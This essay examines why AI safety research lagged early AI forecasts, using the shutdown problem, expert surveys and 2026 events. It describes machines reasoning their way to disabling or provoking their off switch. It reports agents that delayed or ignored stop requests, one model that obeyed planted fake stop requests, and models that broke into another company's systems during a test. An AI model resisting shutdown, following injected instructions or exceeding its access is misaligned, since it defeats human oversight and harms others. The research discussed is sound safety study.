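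Waiting can also make the work quicker, because tools improve. If a job that took 15 years in 1960 would take only five in 1980, someone who expected superintelligence in 1994 lost nothing by waiting until 1980, but someone who expected it in 1980 could not justify waiting that long.

### What someone could have worked out in 1960

Early safety research would have been useful only if there was something to work on. One possible topic required only a theory that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. In their theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

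Suppose a machine gains 10 points for finishing its task and nothing if someone switches it off first. The chance of being switched off is 0.2, and the machine loses 1 point if it disables the switch. Its expected score is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if it leaves the switch alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch.

This machine has a task and enough knowledge to work out that it cannot finish the task once it is shut down. That gives it a reason to resist shutdown, even with no fear of death or wish for freedom. Samuel's and McCarthy's assurances that machines would have no will or ambition of their own therefore do not rule out this risk.

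The obvious fix is to give the machine points for shutting down. If a shutdown earns s points, leaving the switch alone is worth 8 + 0.2s, which exceeds the 9 points from preventing shutdown once s is above 5. But the machine may also be able to get someone to switch it off, again losing 1 point for interfering. That is worth s − 1, which is better than leaving the switch alone once s is above 11.25. The reward therefore has to be between 5 and 11.25. If interfering in either direction loses only 0.1 points, the safe range shrinks to between 9.5 and 10.125, and if it loses none, the reward has to be exactly 10. A more capable machine would probably lose fewer points by interfering, so a reward that worked on an early model could fail on a later one.

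In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. They set out the modern shutdown problem, which is to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. They thought too large a reward for shutting down could be very dangerous, because a machine that could not reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

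They also examined a reward that adjusts itself so that the machine always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. A machine with this reward acts as if nobody will ever press it. In their example, the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the machine can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the machine calculates that the arm is worth 10 points. The machine also has no reason to make even a small effort to ensure that other machines it builds will obey the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution.

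I. J. Good knew the theory and could have done the first of these calculations in 1960. His 1970 story about a machine that corrupts its operators illustrates the same result.

But the calculation may have been hard to think of, even though it is easy to follow. Safety researchers took up this kind of reasoning only in the 2000s, and Burden and colleagues note that this followed a broader trend in AI research. The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver did not weigh probabilities in this way, and neither contained any information about its own off switch. A reader in 1960 could fairly have objected that the imaginary machine was nothing like a real one.

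### The shutdown problem today

Researchers still disagree about how hard the problem is. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the expected-utility maximisers studied in 2015. One shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed later. This is a problem because a useful agent has to be patient enough to carry out long tasks.

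In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent could prefer one way of spending five hours to another, but it would have no preference between running for five hours and running for ten. It would then have no reason to give anything up to run for longer.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained small agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, and that they did nearly as well as possible for each length of game. He objects that this way of scoring hides a loss, which he calls a "safety tax". In one of his examples, an agent has enough steps to collect one of two coins, but can press a button to gain three more steps and collect both. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button, but the specially trained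 agent chooses between the short and long games at random, however many coins the long one offers.

A more drastic proposal is to make shutdown the machine's main goal and its useful work a secondary one. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that such a machine must not achieve its goal by blowing up the world, or release other powerful systems first to make sure it stays off.

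Thorstad also doubts that anyone has shown the problem to be hard in the cases that matter most, when a machine is about to cause a catastrophe. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that after such a request the machine thinks finishing its task is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20. Finishing is then worth −5 on average, which is worse than shutting down, worth 0.

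This works only if the machine's score depends on what people care about. In the original example the machine gets its 10 points whatever anyone thinks, so a request gives it no reason to stop. Soares and colleagues similarly warn that a machine unsure how best to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs satisfy them most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Thorstad is right that the conclusion depends on assumptions about goals, but people could also have examined those assumptions in 1960.

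Researchers can now test real systems. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents at work, and gave the agents a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the agents failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings. The highest rate for any model in any setting was 11.7%. One agent confirmed that a request was genuine but still put off stopping, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". That resembles the machine in the sum, although the agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

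The tests also revealed a difficulty that the sum leaves out. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, the share of requests that Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored in one setting rose from zero to 23%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% in that setting, but it obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files it read. A stranger can easily sabotage an agent that stops whenever it reads an instruction to stop. Someone working from the 1944 theory would have assumed that only authorized people could use the switch.

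### The case against an early start

Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper, while a few worry about how to tame it. One participant in the *Superintelligence Reading Group* replied that studying owl control without a young owl to experiment on was unlikely to be much use, like studying zoology without any animals.

The objection is strong for the 1960s, when researchers had hardly even a precursor of superintelligence to study. They would have had to practise on the programs of the day, which followed rules that people had written and could read. A modern neural network has billions of numerical weights set during training, and Thornley notes that even the engineers who oversee the training have little idea what goes on inside. A method for checking the rules of the General Problem Solver would probably be useless for understanding such a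 network.

More recent safety work has also dated quickly. Burden and colleagues report that Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. Soares and colleagues thought the eventual theory would probably look nothing like theirs.

Theorists with no systems to study may also start from a false assumption and not find out. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a proof that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have earned full marks in training. Thorstad objects that real models apply what they learned in training to new cases. If a model has learned not to steal garden snakes, for example, it will probably leave an albino one alone too. He could cite experiments with trained models, but a critic in 1960 would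 have had no comparable experiments to cite.

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives a more general reason for delay, which Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and which work will help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

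But Ord thought that finding out which direction to take, training people and attracting others to the subject could be worth ten times as much if done early. He also thought that some research has to go in stages, each depending on the one before, so extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was least sure of this point, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

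In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. Someone who believed Simon in 1960 would have expected human-level machines in 20 years. By Ord's reasoning, that person should have spent less time designing safeguards for particular programs and more time stating the problem clearly, teaching it to students and finding out whether the danger was real. Ord also allowed for some early technical research, partly because it could give the subject enough academic credibility to attract more people.

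Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that an agent meeting those conditions is safe to switch off, and a method of training agents to meet them. People could have begun on the conditions and the proof in 1960, but they could not have developed the training method, because it depends on how the machines learn.

### Fields that studied a danger first

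Another participant in the reading group answered the owl objection with examples of research on things that did not yet exist or that nobody could fully test. Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed, and NASA analyses its Mars rovers at length without being able to test them on Mars. The participants' other examples included quantum computing and computer security, which both involve a danger.

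Quantum computers can do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Mathematicians had shown that a large one would break RSA, a widely used encryption method, and by 2014 cryptographers had candidate replacements that they believed would resist such an attack. Nobody had a machine that could carry it out. One participant, who had run programs on an early quantum device, expected to wait at least 20 years for one and probably more than 50. So cryptographers were preparing for a danger that might be further off than the one Simon's forecast implied.

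The security example comes from 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson described how a program trusted with confidential data could leak it without sending any message. For instance, the program might speed up and slow down in a pattern that another program on the same computer could detect. According to the participant, no one exploited this weakness in practice until decades later. Lampson was asking how to confine a program that its user could not trust, a question close to the one AI researchers were neglecting.

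Both cases were easier than AI. Cryptographers knew the mathematical rules that a quantum computer would follow, so they could prove what it would be able to do. Lampson was working with shared computers that already existed and had to anticipate only the attacks. Nobody in 1960 had a comparable description of a thinking machine, and the nearest substitute was the ideal agent of 1944. The comparison therefore supports early work on what any goal-directed machine would have reason to do, but gives much less support to early work on the machine's design.

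### What the neglect cost

The neglect did almost no harm at the time, at least as far as thinking machines are concerned. Nobody lost control of one in the 1960s or 1970s, because nobody managed to build one. (Wiener's warning about simpler machines, already in use and too fast to correct, is a different matter.)

For those who expected superintelligent machines soon, neglecting safety research was not a good decision, even though the machines did not arrive. Simon and Minsky did not know that their forecasts would fail, so they avoided the consequences only by luck. If they had been right about the dates, the machines would have arrived with almost no preparation.

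Any lasting harm from the neglect comes from the delay. If a few people had worked on the off-switch problem from 1965, they might have discovered decades earlier that simple rewards don't solve it, and later researchers could have built on that result. But researchers would still have had to wait for modern neural networks, whose rapid rise Burden and colleagues date to 2012, before they could test much of this work on the systems that mattered.

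The lack of people may have mattered more than the lack of results. A group of three that grew by 7% a year from 1965 would have had about 45 members by 2005. But such steady growth would have been unlikely, given that Michie could not even arrange a second conference. If the group had warned of danger by 1980, it might also have lost credibility when that year passed without it, making the subject harder to revive.

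An earlier start would probably have led to a clearer statement of the problem and a few more people who understood it, but not a finished solution. It would also have required few resources, since the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem has only four authors and is ten pages long.

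## Did safety research grow when belief in near-term AI returned?

More than a thousand people now work on AI safety, and the changes that came shortly before the field grew are evidence about what had held it back. If researchers neglected safety because they doubted the forecasts, we would expect them to take it up once they thought human-level machines were near. If they were putting the problem off, we would expect them to start when machines became visibly more capable. If they feared for their reputations or grants, we would expect them to wait for respectable allies and money, however soon they expected human-level machines.

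### From 1973 to 2013

The 1970s and 1980s are a poor test of the three explanations, because all three predict little safety work in that period. After the Lighthill report, confidence in near-term AI fell along with the field's standing, and the programs were still weak. The 1960s are more informative, because Simon and Minsky were very confident then and there was still almost no safety work.

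The disappointment also changed researchers' habits. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence: where's the philosophical scrutiny?* (2016), an essay by a professor of AI, describes the "AI winter", when the field had a bad reputation and less money. Researchers wanted other scientists to respect them and learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. Some stopped calling their work AI.

The next well-known warning came from outside the field. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented an essay on the "technological singularity" at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, according to the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The singularity is a point at which technical progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Burden and colleagues explain that Vinge relied heavily on Good's intelligence explosion but described the consequences more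 fully, including the "physical extinction of the human race". Even the astronomer Martin Rees, who was worried enough about other dangers to write *Our Final Century*, placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe".

People who expect powerful machines soon have a reason to worry about them, but also a reason to build them first. Eliezer Yudkowsky's belief in near-term superintelligence at first made him want to build one. His Singularity Institute began in 2000 by trying to create an AI friendly to people, because of the enormous benefits it could bring. The institute only later stopped trying to speed up AI and concentrated on the dangers. I. J. Good had likewise begun his 1965 paper by arguing that such a machine should be built early.

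Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and for some years these two small institutes were most of the field. Some experts already expected human-level machines within a few decades while the field was this small. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds of such machines by about 2040 to 2050, and the respondents put the chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. But some of them had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy and were probably more interested in the subject than most researchers, so the survey can't show how common these beliefs were among experts.

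### Bostrom's book and its reception

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and in 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial.

Most AI researchers were less impressed. In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at one of the field's main conferences, in Phoenix. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. On a panel afterwards, Oren Etzioni, who directed an AI institute in Seattle, drew supportive laughter when he called the talk blissfully free of data, though he admitted that the problem made the lack of data unavoidable.

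The professor writing in Prospect attributed the cool reception mainly to the caution researchers had learned in the AI winter, but also wrote that many researchers thought essential parts of a superintelligent machine were still missing. Concern for reputation and doubt about the forecasts therefore both contributed, probably often in the same people. The professor received one of the Musk-funded grants to study, with a philosopher, how machines could make ethical decisions. The grant brought a mainstream researcher closer to the subject, although the project was about AI well short of superintelligence.

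Respectability also mattered to people with no career in AI to protect. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, for focusing so much on AI risk. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says he was wrong. He had assumed that if the danger were so large, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be responding to it. (He now works for a foundation that funds AI safety, so he has some reason to see it this way.) This is a different problem from fear of embarrassment. Respectable institutions can stay silent for a long time if everybody takes their silence as evidence that there is no danger.

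### What the surveys show

People who had published at leading AI conferences have been surveyed repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of a fourth round, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

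| Survey | Even odds that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds that machines can take over every occupation | Want society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for machines that could do every task moved by one year, but the share who wanted more safety research rose by 19 percentage points. Over the next two years, the date moved 18 years closer, and the share rose by only 4 points. If belief in near-term AI had driven support for safety research, the larger rise should have come in the second period.

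Only 167 people answered the safety question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, though a 19-point difference is hard to attribute to chance. The question also asked about priority relative to the current level. As the field grew, answering "more" meant asking for a larger total effort, so support may have risen faster than the percentages did.

Estimates of the danger did not closely follow the predicted dates for AI either. The median estimate for the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. On a more direct question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

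Grace and colleagues also came close to measuring whether AI researchers were postponing work on a danger they took seriously. They described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", which is much the same as Wiener's point about the bottle factory. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Some may have had good reasons, such as not knowing where to begin. Still, these answers together resemble McCarthy's view in 1972 that the danger was real and the work could wait.

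The forecast dates are less reliable than they look. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but respondents in 2023 expected machines to reach the occupation milestone almost 70 years after the task milestone. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found other signs that the experts were improvising. In 2022 they expected an AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had already reached that standard in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after that survey and met five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

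Alexander suspects that many respondents chose whatever timeline sounded reasonable. They worked on particular problems, such as computer vision, and may never have thought about how far off human-level machines were. An expectation that depends so much on the wording of a question is unlikely to make many people change careers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

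### Did funders' long timelines delay the field?

A few large donors paid for much of the early safety work, so their expectations may have mattered more than those of the average researcher. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accuses one of these donors, the foundation Open Philanthropy, of basing its funding decisions on bad forecasts. As late as 2020, he writes, its position centred on a report by Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was about 30 years away. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at around 5% in another report. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him that views like these would determine his institute's chances of a grant. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

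Several people who had worked at or closely with the foundation responded. One agreed that 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin was a fair summary of its beliefs around 2020, but thought these beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always want to act on the possibility that AI will come sooner, which is the case they can do most to influence. The person who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 wrote that a 10 to 50% chance of AI by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". This person had also spent much time on what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

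Yudkowsky objected that when funders tell researchers that the danger is probably distant and unlikely to kill everyone, they tend to get papers that do more harm than good. He also suspected that researchers knew which opinions their funders preferred. But one of the foundation's defenders had seen a member of its staff refuse to share an opinion at a research centre it funded, for fear that grantees would adopt it.

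The defenders are more convincing when they argue that long timelines didn't stop the funding, since the foundation paid for safety research while expecting AI to take about 30 years. It is less clear whether long timelines slowed the funding. A foundation that expected AI in ten years would presumably have spent faster, but one defender recalled that few projects in 2020 were ready for more money. Neither side gave figures that would settle this.

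A standard from this dispute can also be applied to the 1970s. In 2016 the foundation's leader wrote that a chance of more than 10% within 20 years was important to making AI risk a high priority. In the 1972 poll, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years. If they meant a chance of at least 50%, the average probability across all respondents was at least 0.27 × 50%, or 13.5%. That would have been enough to justify a serious effort by the foundation's later standard, but no foundation in 1972 was willing to act on it.

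The dispute also involved reputation. One commenter had heard that academics dismissed Yudkowsky's institute as cranks, and that the foundation worried about losing credibility if it seemed close to the institute. The same commenter recalled a grant report in which the foundation considered giving the institute between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lower figure because of the signal it would send. Part of this is hearsay, but if it is right, the foundation's concern for its reputation led it to give less than its beliefs about AI would have allowed.

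Another commenter described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important without concluding that it was dangerous. So people can believe in near-term AI without saying so publicly, although there is no sign that anyone kept quiet for this reason in the 1960s.

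### The years since 2022

The safety field grew quickly in these years. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* estimates that it had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy and other subjects. A 2022 estimate was about 400. Both counts are rough because they cover organisations known for safety work, which leaves out many university researchers and includes some people who mostly do other things. Philanthropists gave the field about $110 million to $130 million in 2024. Matthews expects companies to invest at least $650 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, about 5,000 times as much, though the philanthropic figure excludes the companies' own spending on safety.

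Technical safety groups had begun to multiply by about 2020, when the average surveyed researcher still expected human-level machines around 2060. Language models were already improving quickly by then, and the foundation had been making grants for years. The people who joined these groups may well have expected AI sooner than their colleagues did. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers concerned with AI safety and other existential risks gave a median date of 2033 for general AI and a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

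Other experts expect to wait longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. The survey's definition of general AI covered only mainly non-physical work, so it should be easier to meet than one that requires machines to do every task.

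In the next round, the institute asked how the speed of progress would affect the danger, a connection that nobody reported from the 1972 answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress would leave less time to adapt. So for these experts, doubting that powerful AI will come soon is a reason to worry less, as the disbelief explanation requires. But a 2% chance of catastrophe under slow progress would still not justify ignoring the subject.

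Researchers closer to the technology tend to expect more from it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people in the leading companies that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

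A smaller poll by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 suggested that opinion had moved further, though its sample was too small and too different from the earlier ones to measure a trend. According to Playtech's Romanian-language report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% of the 103 researchers polled thought general AI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

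### Short forecasts and calls for precaution

By 2026 some of the people with the shortest forecasts were also asking for restraint. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Simon and Minsky also made short forecasts in the 1960s, but they didn't ask for anything like this.

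Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Nobody in the 1960s could point to an incident like this. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the researchers running the test did not know what the models were doing, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a swarm of 700 agents that hacked the company to solve a problem.

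In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, with no date attached. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These views come from people who chose to speak, so they don't show what the average employee thinks.

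International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Coxon also said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press while people in the companies express fear in private. The disbelief explanation predicts nearly the reverse, with bold forecasts and private doubts. However, Coxon had just resigned in protest and may exaggerate how widely others share his fears.

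Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

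The waiting period applies to the step on which Good based his intelligence explosion. If a company needed 180 days to produce each new generation, a 90-day wait would cut the number produced in three years from about six to four. People would have more time to examine each model, but improvement would continue. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules that would serve their own interests, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can meet expensive requirements more easily than a small rival, but it is less persuasive when applied to Coxon, who gave up his job.

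The people who signed the letter also differ from the researchers of the 1960s in ways that have little to do with how soon they expect advanced AI. Some of them work for companies that hire people to study safety. Hubinger's job did not exist in 1964, and people who take such jobs are probably already worried about AI's risks. The wider field is still divided about slowing down. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and the same share said slower progress would.

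### Too many changes at once

Since 2022, shorter forecasts for advanced AI, working systems, observed failures and much more money have arrived almost together. Each could have increased safety research without the others. A student can now test whether a model obeys a request to stop, which makes the subject easier to study even for someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away. Companies also need models that follow instructions to have a product they can sell, which gives them a reason to pay for some safety work.

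The influences also strengthen each other. Better systems shorten the forecasts and attract investment, which pays for safety teams and still better systems. A failure such as the Hugging Face break-in shows both that models can escape control and how capable they have become.

Individual changes of mind are also hard to interpret. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now chairs the International AI Safety Report. He has said that he and others had expected AI to take "decades or centuries" but that it might take only a few years. His forecast and his priorities changed together, but he had also seen AI improve faster than he expected, so the new forecast alone may not explain his new priorities.
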